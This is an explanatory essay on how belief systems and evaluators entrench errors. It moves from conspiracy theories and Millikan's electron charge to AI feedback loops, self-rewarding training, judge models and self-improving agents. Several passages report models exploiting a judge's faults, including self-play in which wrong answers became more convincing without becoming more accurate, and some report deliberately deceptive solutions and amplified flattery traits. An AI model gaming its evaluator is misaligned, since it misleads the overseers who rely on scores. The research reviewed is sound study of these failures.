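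Nguyen adds that the successful prediction gives followers some reason to trust the leader more. It shouldn't increase their trust, because people who think there are no ghosts would have predicted the same denials. But a follower who never asks what the rival view predicts will count each denial as a success for the leader. Something similar happened in 2016 on an online forum whose members believed that a pizzeria was holding child slaves. One of them, Edgar Welch, entered the restaurant with an assault rifle, found no children and gave himself up. Other members took his report as evidence that he was a paid actor.

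When believers explain away evidence against a conspiracy theory by assuming that more people are in on the plot, they make the theory less likely, though they can ignore this. If each person has an independent 95% chance of keeping the secret, 20 people will all keep it about 36% of the time, and 100 people less than 1% of the time. Many believers do respond to evidence. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that short conversations in which an AI model addressed people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory reduced their belief by about a fifth on average.

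Distrust of outsiders can also be correct. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have been right to regard most people around him as corrupt and hostile to the truth. His beliefs would have had much the same structure as those of an echo chamber's members, so the structure alone doesn't show that a belief is false.

### Claims that fit any outcome

In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same character sketch, taken largely from an astrology book, but told each of them it was personal. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. It included statements that hardly anyone could deny, such as that the reader was sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved.

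*Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (Boudry and Braeckman, 2011) distinguishes two ways of protecting a belief system. An epistemic defence mechanism is a structural feature of the system that deflects evidence and arguments. An immunising strategy is an argument that someone brings in from outside the system to protect it. A healer who says his tablets "restore balance" makes a claim with a built-in defence mechanism, because nobody knows what imbalance would look like. If he promises a cure within a week and, when it doesn't come, says the tablets were stale, he is using an immunising strategy.

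A chapter of Boudry's *Here be Dragons* (2011) describes five types of these defences: equivocation, explanations made up after the event, conspiracy thinking, changing the rules of play, and invisible escape clauses. A psychic uses an invisible escape clause when she says that her powers fade when sceptics are present. In one form of equivocation, also common in philosophy, someone defends the bold claim that right and wrong are whatever a culture says they are. Under pressure he retreats to the safe claim that cultures disagree about right and wrong, then returns to the bold one when the critic has gone. Nicholas Shackel named this after the motte and bailey, a medieval castle with a strong but unpleasant tower and a pleasant courtyard that is hard to defend.

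A prophecy with a date should be harder to protect from refutation. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who had predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucer. When neither came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The psychologists reported that committed members kept their faith and eagerly began to seek converts. Their book became the classic account of how belief survives refutation.

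In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found that much of this account is false. The group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. Riecken, whom members revered as "Brother Henry", openly doubted the prophecy that night, then came back and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote her message about the cancelled flood only after he returned. The group soon dissolved, and she told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a physical rescue.

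The psychologists also protected their own theory. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, which the book treats as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, Martin spent an hour and a half explaining it to an air force sergeant, which the book presents as an example of energetic recruiting. With this much freedom in what to count as recruiting, the psychologists were almost certain to find that the group's behavior confirmed their theory.

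Kelly may overstate how completely the believers gave up. The historian Aaron Gulyas objected in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that the leaders' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. One of them, Charles Laughead, suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly calls this backtracking, but it also looks like an after-the-fact explanation. The vaguer belief in contact with aliens outlasted the dated prediction.

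### Checking the unwelcome result harder

People can also preserve an error by choosing evidence that supports it. In another of Nguyen's examples, a man who believes in the Paleo diet picks advisers because they believe in it too, then treats their agreement as evidence that he is right. Each adviser may have reached that view independently, but he guaranteed their agreement by choosing them for it.

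A scientist can do something similar without meaning to, by looking for faults only in results that surprise her. A balance might have two faults, one that adds 3 grams and one that subtracts 3, so that it correctly shows 100 grams for a 100-gram sample. If she expects 97, she wonders why the reading is high. She finds and repairs the fault that adds 3 grams, gets 97 and stops looking, which leaves her with a less accurate reading than she started with.

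In *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Jeng reports the historian Peter Galison's suggestion that this happened to Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas in 1915. They were measuring a number that relates an electron's magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and got 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. Later groups obtained values closer to 2.

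Jeng's clearest case is a search for free quarks, particles whose charge should be a third or two-thirds of an electron's. William Fairbank's group measured the charges on small metal spheres and got −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328, very close to what the quark theory required. The group then added a random number to its original data and removed it only after finishing the calculations, so nobody could tell during the analysis whether a result looked right. This time the charges were 0.189 and 0.253, which fit no major theory.

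*Not Normal* (2016) compared many measurements and found that, in physics, two measurements of the same quantity are more likely to agree if they were published close together in time. It found no such effect in medical results. Physicists' expectations would explain the pattern, but so would shared equipment and methods.

### The charge of the electron

The best-known story of this kind concerns Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron by watching oil drops move through air between charged plates. His 1917 value was about 0.6% too low. Richard Feynman later said that each measurement after Millikan's was a little higher than the last, because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their number was far above his than when it was close.

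SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) compares this story with 17 values published from 1913 to 1951. The table gives eight of them, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.6022.

| Year | Physicist | Method | Published charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0032 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
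| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 |
| 1939 | Dunnington | X-rays | 1.6019 ± 0.0001 |

These values don't show a long, slow climb. The list has no new measurement between 1917 and 1928, then the X-ray values rise past the modern one within three years. The later oil-drop results lie on both sides of the modern value, and one is lower than Millikan's. Wadlund's result fits Feynman's suspicion best. It almost matched Millikan's and missed the modern value by more than four times its stated uncertainty, but one result is weak evidence for a general habit.

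Published values don't include the results physicists discarded, so Feynman could still be right about what happened in some laboratories. Jeng notes that Millikan himself threw out a few drops because their charges were too far from the value he believed in, although he wrote that he had reported every drop from 60 consecutive days.

The main cause of Millikan's error was a faulty measurement of the viscosity of air, which he needed to know for his experiment. NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts* explains that he relied almost entirely on a measurement by one of his students, who had made a subtle mistake. Even an honest experimenter could not have found the mistake by repeating the experiment with more drops.

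### Why coherence does not help

Millikan's wrong value for the electron's charge also fitted well with the rest of physics. The Faraday constant, the charge on a mole of electrons, equals the charge of one electron multiplied by the Avogadro constant, the number of electrons in a mole. Physicists could measure the Faraday constant directly, and its modern value is about 96,485 coulombs. Dividing that by Millikan's charge gives an Avogadro constant of 6.061 × 10²³, while the correct figure is 6.022 × 10²³. Millikan's charge was too low and the resulting Avogadro constant too high by the same factor, so multiplying them still gave the right Faraday constant.

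The error then spread to X-ray measurements. Physicists used the Avogadro constant to calculate the distance between atoms in a crystal, and used crystals to measure the wavelengths of X-rays. These wavelengths agreed with Millikan's value for the electron's charge because they partly depended on it. In the 1920s physicists learned to measure the wavelengths with ruled gratings, plates with fine lines whose spacing they could check without knowing anything about atoms. From these wavelengths they could calculate the distance between atoms in the crystal, then the Avogadro constant, then the electron's charge, and the result disagreed with Millikan's. According to NIST, the two methods agreed when physicists put the correct viscosity of air into his original data.

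False beliefs can be as coherent as true ones. People make a system of beliefs more coherent by adding beliefs that fit and dropping ones that don't. If the starting point is false, both steps can lead them further from the truth. Nguyen thinks people may come to deny climate change this way, through many small mistakes that build up into a consistent but misleading picture. Reflective equilibrium has the same weakness, because people may have adjusted everything else to fit a judgement that was wrong from the beginning.

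### Models that learn from people who learned from models

AI could create a similar circle on a large scale. Developers train language models on what people write and prefer, and people form some of their views by talking to the models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge.

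The mathematical model has one AI adviser and a group of people who want to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, each person takes a noisy measurement, combines it with the adviser's estimate and passes the result back to the adviser. People treat the adviser as an independent source, although its estimate already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The adviser learns their inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone.

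The outcome depends on the product (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, where *N* − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the adviser gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the adviser's. Each round trip from the people to the adviser and back multiplies the recycled confidence by this product. If the product is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and the group converges on the truth. If it is 1.1, one unit of confidence from the first round counts as about 13,800 units after 100 round trips, while a new measurement counts as only one. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 whenever both weights exceed 0.1.

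Qiu and colleagues prove that above that threshold, the group has no chance of settling on the true value. The theorem counts any other value as false, however close, so a group with good early measurements might lock in an estimate with only a tiny error. The model also assumes that people never account for the loop. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people check facts, that models have some sources of ability independent of humans, and that people may trust an adviser less as the group grows.

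They also ran simulations in which the language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people who consulted an authority on a disputed question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played the authority, which drew its opinions from the group. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the simulated people were told to trust the authority and received no new evidence. Since one small model played every part, its biases may also have influenced where the groups ended up.

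Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a set of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

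Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human data. People whose messages become less varied also aren't necessarily more mistaken, since a group converging on the truth loses variety too.

### Judge models and familiar answers

The loop can also run without people when developers train new models on the outputs that a judge model prefers. If the judge favours outputs like its own, each round can make the next model more like the judge.

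Early evidence that models prefer their own answers was uncertain. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured its own answers about 10 percentage points more often than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points more often, but that GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. They had too little data to be sure that the preference was real. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng trained models to recognise their own summaries of news articles, and found that models that became better at this also preferred their own summaries more strongly.

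A model might rate its own answers highly because they are better. To account for this, Koki Wataoka and colleagues compared models' ratings with human ones in 2024. Models gave higher scores than people did to text that was predictable to them, whether or not they had written it. If this finding is right, using a judge model from a different company may not solve the problem, because similar text is predictable to models trained on similar data. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may be different now.

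An evaluator with this preference could make an early error permanent. Suppose it favours a familiar but bad style of argument. Developers train the next model on the arguments it selects, which makes the style even more familiar to that model, and then use that model as the next judge. (Models that compete for a judge's approval may also learn to exploit its faults.) The studies measured only single judgements, so they support the first step of this cycle but don't show how far it would go over several generations.

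Luck can also make an early error permanent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that score better on a set of test questions. Suppose the current version would average 70% on such questions but happened to score 74% on this set. A new version that would average 72% and scores 72% on this set will be rejected, even though it is better. If the system keeps reusing the same questions, it will keep comparing new versions with the lucky score. The paper presents this as a possible mechanism and has not isolated its effect from those of other mechanisms.

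### Why some resistance is necessary

Using new questions for every comparison would remove that barrier but could cause a different problem. *The Winner's Curse* proves that if most proposed changes are slightly harmful and the test is too small to show it, a system that accepts any measured gain will get worse over time, even though every change it accepted looked like an improvement. Requiring a clear gain slows this decline but also rejects some small, real improvements.

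People also need some firmness. Barnett had roughly the right value but moved away from it after hearing of a famous colleague's result. If the physician dropped her comparison with untreated patients whenever a grateful patient objected to it, she could never use it to find her mistakes. A standard can expose errors only if people sometimes trust it over conflicting beliefs and impressions.

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position he had calculated. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever confirmed that it existed.

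Le Verrier twice protected Newton's theory by proposing a planet nobody had seen, first Neptune and then Vulcan, much as a conspiracy theorist adds another conspirator. But he also said where the planets should be, so other people could find out that he was wrong about Vulcan. Astronomers still kept Newton's theory, but they kept publishing the size of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for it.

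## Can a language model improve its judgement without an outside check?

Observers could point a telescope at the sky to test Le Verrier's predictions. Developers of language models often have no cheap test of this kind, so some of them let a model grade its own work. This is called self-rewarding training, and it repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. The same model judges those answers without seeing the correct one.
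3. Developers train the model to make the answers it approved more likely and the answers it rejected less likely.
4. The newly trained model answers more questions and judges those answers too.

Because the same model writes and judges, each round changes how it does both. No new information about the world comes in, so any improvement must come from the model doing more reliably what it could already do, such as noticing its own mistakes.

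### Asking a model to check its work

In the simplest test of this ability, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again, with no further training. In 2023 this usually lowered accuracy. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

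Earlier studies had reported gains, but the experimenters used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. With that help, even someone guessing at random would improve on a multiple-choice test. Huang and colleagues also had three copies of a model debate each problem. The debates reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine separate responses.

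Newer models do better, especially when an answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets many variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Finding a solution is hard, but anyone can check one by going down the list. A second attempt removed about 66% of the errors on average and made a correct answer wrong on at most 2.1% of puzzles. On harder tests of general reasoning and knowledge, it changed up to 13% of all answers from right to wrong.

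Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models that anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. The net effect depends on a simple formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*

Here *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, *R* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *H* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Suppose *R* is 30% and *H* is 5%. A model with an *A* of 60% gains 9 points because it has many errors to correct, but a model with an *A* of 95% loses about 3 points, even though it is just as good at revising.

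A strong model's remaining errors may also be harder to correct. In Li (2026), *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a more accurate DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%. But the DeepSeek model made about 30 errors, so its rate is based on about five corrections.

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes. Models had some of this ability without such training. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues planted errors in models' reasoning, and the models often corrected them within the same answer. The 2023 finding is therefore out of date as a general claim, though a model that reviews a correct answer can still change it to a wrong one.

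### A theorem about growing confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that a simplified version of self-rewarding training converges. In this version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer, rather than a verdict the model writes. Training therefore rewards the model for giving the answers it already tends to give.

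Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia, and it gives "Sydney" a probability of 55% and "Canberra" 45%. If each round of training squares the odds, Sydney rises to 60%, 69%, 83% and then 96%. This counts as success under the theorem, which defines error as the share of questions on which the model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less, where δ is a small number we choose. The definition doesn't depend on whether the top answer is true.

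After *T* rounds with *n* pairs of answers in each, this error is at most the following, leaving out a constant and some logarithms:

1/(γδ√*n*) × [1/√*c* + √κ₀ / (1 + √(*nc*))^((*T* − 1)/2)]

Because of the first factor, using four times as many pairs halves the bound. The number κ₀ measures the starting model's uncertainty by averaging, over questions, 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. Its influence shrinks exponentially with each round because *T* appears in an exponent.

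The proof assumes that the model can represent the ideal result of each update. It also assumes that the favourite answer always has a probability of at least *c*, on every question and in every round, and that it always beats the runner-up by a margin γ. One training setting must shrink as *n* grows.

These assumptions limit how much the exponential term can improve the bound. Since *c* is a minimum that includes the starting model, κ₀ cannot be larger than 1/*c*. The term that fades is therefore never larger than the one that remains, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Those rounds reduce the starting model's uncertainty without changing which answer it prefers, so a model that preferred Sydney ends up sure of Sydney.

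A model can become more accurate by becoming surer of the answers it already favours. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with two possible answers each. It gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30, so it averages 54%. If training makes it always give the answer it already gives most often to each question, it will get 70% right. It has gained 16 points without any outside information, but it now gets the other 30 questions wrong every time.

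*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that many methods work this way, including those that reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. These methods help when the model's confidence matches correctness and fail badly otherwise. In the experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every such method, and how soon it fell depended mainly on the starting model. On small training sets, however, the model did not collapse even when all its initial majority answers were wrong, which doesn't fit the simple arithmetic.

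### Searching for answers that fit together

A model that considers each question separately may miss mistakes that show up when it compares its answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) treats several methods of self-improvement as searches for the most coherent set of answers. It measures the coherence of a set by the probability that a pretrained model, which has learned to predict a large body of text, assigns to the whole set. This is the probability of the first answer, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

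The search picks a question at random, removes its current answer and has the model answer again with all its other answers in view, repeating this many times. Debate is a case of this search with only two items, the arguments for and against a claim, where each side rewrites its argument after reading the other's. Bootstrapping, in which a model uses its earlier answers as examples for later ones, approximates the same search. Internal coherence maximisation has the closely related goal of finding labels that all predict one another.

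Qiu and colleagues compare the result to reflective equilibrium, because the search adjusts answers until they fit one another. But the pretrained model determines what counts as fitting, and the search never revises that standard.

A small example shows how coherent answers can be wrong. Suppose we ask a model why July is warmer than January in London, and in which month the Earth is nearest the Sun. The correct answers are the tilt of the Earth's axis and January. The model gives the four combinations these probabilities:

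| Why July is warmer | Earth nearest the Sun | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | January | 0.30 |
| Tilt | July | 0.25 |
| Distance from the Sun | July | 0.40 |
| Distance from the Sun | January | 0.05 |

If the model answers each question separately, it chooses "tilt" (55%) and "July" (65%), and only "tilt" is right. The most coherent pair is "distance" and "July", which are both wrong. Starting from the separate answers, a search that always takes the likelier answer can reach that pair in one step. If it keeps "July" and reconsiders "tilt", it switches to "distance", which is likelier by 0.40 to 0.25. If it instead keeps "tilt" and reconsiders "July" first, it switches to "January", which is likelier by 0.30 to 0.25, and gets both right.

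Asking more questions can help. Suppose we also ask whether it is winter in Sydney when it is summer in London. After "tilt", the model gives "yes" a probability of 99%. After "distance", it gives "yes" only 60%, since being nearer the Sun should warm the whole Earth at once. The correct set of three answers then has a probability of 0.30 × 0.99, or about 0.30. The wrong pair has a probability of 0.24 when followed by "yes" and 0.16 when followed by "no", so the correct set is the most probable. But if the model fails to detect the conflict and gives "yes" 99% either way, the wrong pair followed by "yes" is still the most probable, at about 0.40.

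Qiu and colleagues respond to the worry about coherent falsehoods by arguing that a pretrained model already knows so much that most false systems will conflict with something it has learned. They concede that it remains open whether this is enough to single out the best set of answers. They also prove that a worst-case guarantee on accuracy is highest when the pretrained model is as close as possible to the process that generates the answers, but they have not compared their method directly with rival ones.

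In practice, a language model learns to imitate the people who wrote its training text. If most of them thought that the Earth is nearest the Sun in July, imitating them better will not correct the mistake.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues ran the search with a small Llama model on sets of 100 GSM8K problems. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate problems. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round required the answer key. Meta, which developed the model, reports 44.4% for it with a different prompt, so the search may mostly have brought out ability the model already had.

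Another experiment used a very small model to tell honest mathematical solutions from deceptive ones that GPT-5 had written on request. When the model rated solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher ratings. But when the researchers measured how well each solution fitted with others on related problems, the honest ones scored higher.

Searching for coherent answers can also lead a model to the wrong distinction. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort politicians' and pundits' statements into true and false. Most methods sorted them by political leaning instead, because that pattern was more prominent. The researchers also mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, but no method reliably assigned high confidence to the first and low confidence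 to the second. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the better poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. Internal coherence maximisation did no better than guessing, since nothing in a model's concept of a good poem involves mentioning the sun.

### More convincing, not more correct

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), Zhou tested whether a judge's approval tracks the truth in self-play, where one model both writes the answers and judges them. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K problems. The model had to answer without first working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou also compared its answers with the correct ones but did not use that comparison in training.

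After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge passed had risen from 0.716 to 0.938, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The wrong answers had become more convincing, even though they were shorter on average. They were neatly laid out but contained bad arithmetic. Judges from other model families also accepted many of them.

As a control, Zhou kept the same training method but rewarded answers for exactly matching the correct one. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy barely changed. The inflated pass rate therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method.

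The gap between a judge's pass rate and the true accuracy cannot be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, because the pass rate can exceed accuracy only if the judge passes wrong answers. If accuracy is *A*, the limit is 1 − *A*. With a starting accuracy of 0.209, the limit was 0.791, and the gap reached 0.735. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 0.836, so the limit was only 0.164, and the gap was 0.086.

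Zhou also found a remedy. Telling the judge to solve the problem again before giving its verdict did little, and it still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one on display, it passed 1.2%. The judge could solve about 93% of the problems, but seeing an answer had misled it. Zhou then had the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer, and used the comparison between the two answers as the reward. This stopped the inflation, though accuracy stayed about the same. The remedy also needs a competent judge, since writing an answer first made the smallest judge slightly worse in a test on programming problems.

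Inflation is not inevitable. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, it appeared in three of five runs. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge beforehand so that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. Over 100 training steps, its average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the trained model's true accuracy. The judge in *J-Zero* (2026) was updated alongside the model it judged, and its score on a separate test of judges rose from 92.61 to 93.95. That is a small gain, but it shows that a judge can change inside the loop without getting worse. (Checking a judge on a separate test like this requires outside labels.)

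### Copying is safer than competing

Self-training might also strengthen a model's quirks. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (an operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further). They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for people. In the first set of experiments, each new model began as a fresh copy of the original and learned to imitate the previous model's outputs.

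The traits mostly faded or stayed the same. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if it rose at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth cycle or later. When models learned from documents written by earlier models, 12 of 270 trials met this threshold. Amplification was just as fragile when models learned from chat responses. For example, the optimistic trait grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but died out when it learned from 26. Models whose traits grew usually became less coherent, and one ended up replying almost entirely in lucky emojis.

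When the researchers trained each model from the previous one instead of starting afresh, and pushed it towards its predecessor's outputs and away from the original model's, traits now grew reliably. The models often remained fairly coherent, though their sentences became shorter. When the researchers restarted each cycle from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

The experiments used small models, small training sets and only 12 test questions per trait. Even so, they bear on the worry that a judge's preference for familiar text could reinforce itself. Training a model to imitate earlier outputs rarely made a trait stronger, but repeatedly training it to prefer those outputs to the original model's did.

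### Why the results differ

The convergence theorem and the self-play study are compatible because they concern different things. Fu and colleagues prove that a model will come to trust its favourite answers, and Zhou shows that a judge can come to approve of nearly everything without any change in accuracy. Neither result shows that a model's answers become truer. Whether they do seems to depend on three conditions.

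The first is whether the model is usually right to begin with. If it is, making it more consistent raises its accuracy, as in the example of the 100 questions, but a model that favours a popular mistake will make that mistake more consistently. Within one training run, a model may be usually right on some questions and usually wrong on others, so a higher average accuracy may hide wrong answers that have become harder to correct.

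The model also needs a way to check an answer that doesn't depend on how convincing the answer looks. In a SAT puzzle it can check each condition, and in Zhou's remedy it compares the answer with its own. Making answers to different questions consistent may work for a similar reason, since a convincing false answer to one question can still contradict a true answer to another. The judge in the self-play study had the knowledge to reject most of the wrong answers, but didn't use it until it had to write its own answer.

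Finally, it matters whether errors accumulate from round to round. Roe and colleagues could stop traits from growing by returning to the original model. Qiu and colleagues' search sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers, so they generated half of each round's new answers using only the starting examples. Returning to a fixed starting point limits drift but keeps the old errors, as freezing an evaluator does.

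The second condition is the hardest to meet outside mathematics and programming. Zhou's remedy depends on checking whether two answers match, and the study leaves open-ended answers to future work. A judge could write its own argument about free will before reading someone else's, but comparing the two would not be a reliable test of quality, because good arguments can differ and bad ones could easily reach the same conclusion.

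## How can improvement be told from drift when the evaluator also changes?

Suppose developers let an essay-writing system revise both itself and the judge model that marks its essays out of 100. The average mark rises from 60 in January to 75 in June. The increase could reflect better essays, a more lenient judge, easier questions, or a combination of these.

The developers can separate them if they saved the earlier versions. They give the January and June systems the same questions and have both judges mark every essay:

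| | January judge | June judge |
|---|---|---|
| January system | 60 | 72 |
| June system | 63 | 75 |

The questions are now the same, so they can't explain any difference in scores. Both judges rate the June system only 3 points higher than the January system. The June judge scores the same essays 12 points higher than the January judge did, so most of the apparent progress came from the judge becoming more lenient.

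Whenever an evaluator changes, Pu and colleagues recommend testing saved versions under both the old and new evaluators. They also recommend testing an unchanged system repeatedly, because a gain of 3 points is weak evidence of improvement if an unchanged system's scores vary that much by chance. An evaluator can also change without the developers' knowledge, such as when the company that runs it updates its instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates such a change by telling the same model to grade more strictly on the same scale of 0 to 4.

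The table would have been harder to interpret if the January judge had given both systems 60, while the June judge had given the January system 60 and the June system 75. The June judge may have started detecting a merit that the January judge missed, or it may have become biased towards the June system's style. Marking the essays again shows that the judges disagree, but not which of them is right. To find out, the developers need an anchor, such as a set of essays that experienced teachers have marked.

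### Drift under a fixed evaluator

A fixed evaluator can also favor the wrong changes to a system, although it would keep developers from mistaking drift for improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluator drift, in which the criteria change, from selection distortion, which a fixed but biased evaluator can cause.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a system can get worse with every update even as its score on a fixed test rises. For example, suppose a program can solve 20 problems but takes longer than the test's one-minute limit on each, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program solve one problem within the limit but leaves it unable to solve another. After ten updates it scores 10, but it can now solve only 10 problems, however long it runs. The test measured speed correctly every time. The paper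 proposes keeping the short limit for everyday testing and sometimes retesting with a longer one.

### Three tests from philosophy

Philosophers have suggested other signs that a new standard is better than the old one. One is that it explains why the old standard succeeded. Weierstrass's definition of limits, for example, preserved nearly all the results of the old calculus and showed why dropping the small quantity *h* had given correct answers.

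Developers can easily measure part of this by keeping a list of judgements that people have confirmed and counting how many the new evaluator still gets right. Pu and colleagues describe systems that accept an update only if the updated system still solves earlier tasks, and others that limit how much an update may reduce performance on those tasks. But the list should contain only judgements that something besides the old standard has confirmed. The physician's first method seemed to show that her remedy worked in the first winter, and she was right to reject that result when she used her better method.

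It is harder to measure whether a new evaluator can explain the old one's successes than whether it keeps them, since it could keep them by memorising the old verdicts. It would be more convincing if, before anyone checked, the new evaluator could identify the cases the old one had got wrong.

Whewell proposed another sign of improvement, the successful prediction of new kinds of fact. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is success at a kind of task that played no part in the revision. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment like this with simulated four-legged robots. An AI system wrote reward functions, formulas that score a robot's movements during training. The researchers searched for better systems by testing them only on walking. In half of the searches, they made the test harder over time by adding tasks with obstacles in the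 robot's path. They then had the best system from each search write reward functions for jumping.

All five searches with the changing test produced robots that jumped, compared with three of the five with a fixed test. The robots' bodies reached an average height of 0.365 metres with the changing test and 0.306 metres with the fixed one. Ten searches are not many, but jumping is a good check on the new test because the researchers had not used it to design or select anything.

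Another sign of improvement, which Peirce stressed, is that inquirers reach the same conclusion from different starting points. Developers can test for this by running the whole process from several different starting systems and checking whether the resulting evaluators agree. Such runs are expensive, and apart from the robot experiment, the main results in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* come from one search with each method in each area. Agreement is also weak evidence if all the starting systems learned from similar data, because they may share the same errors, as the cook's three faulty thermometers did.

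### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The practical successors of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine test changes to their code instead of proving them beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a growing collection of coding agents that edit their own code, and ranks them by their scores on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. An agent with a high score may produce poor descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop further by pooling each agent's results with those of its descendants. HyperAgents extends the approach beyond coding and lets the system revise the agent that does the editing.

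These systems all use a fixed criterion. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues first posted in June 2026, the evaluators change along with the agents they judge. "Red Queen" refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Chen and colleagues see the system as part of a wider move to improve evaluators using the same loops they supervise.

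The search proceeds in epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator marks the work of every agent that depends on it.
2. Meanwhile, the search edits copies of the evaluator and tests these challengers on an anchor. For reviewers of scientific papers, the anchor is a set of papers that people accepted or rejected. For graders of mathematical proofs, it is a set of proofs with human marks.
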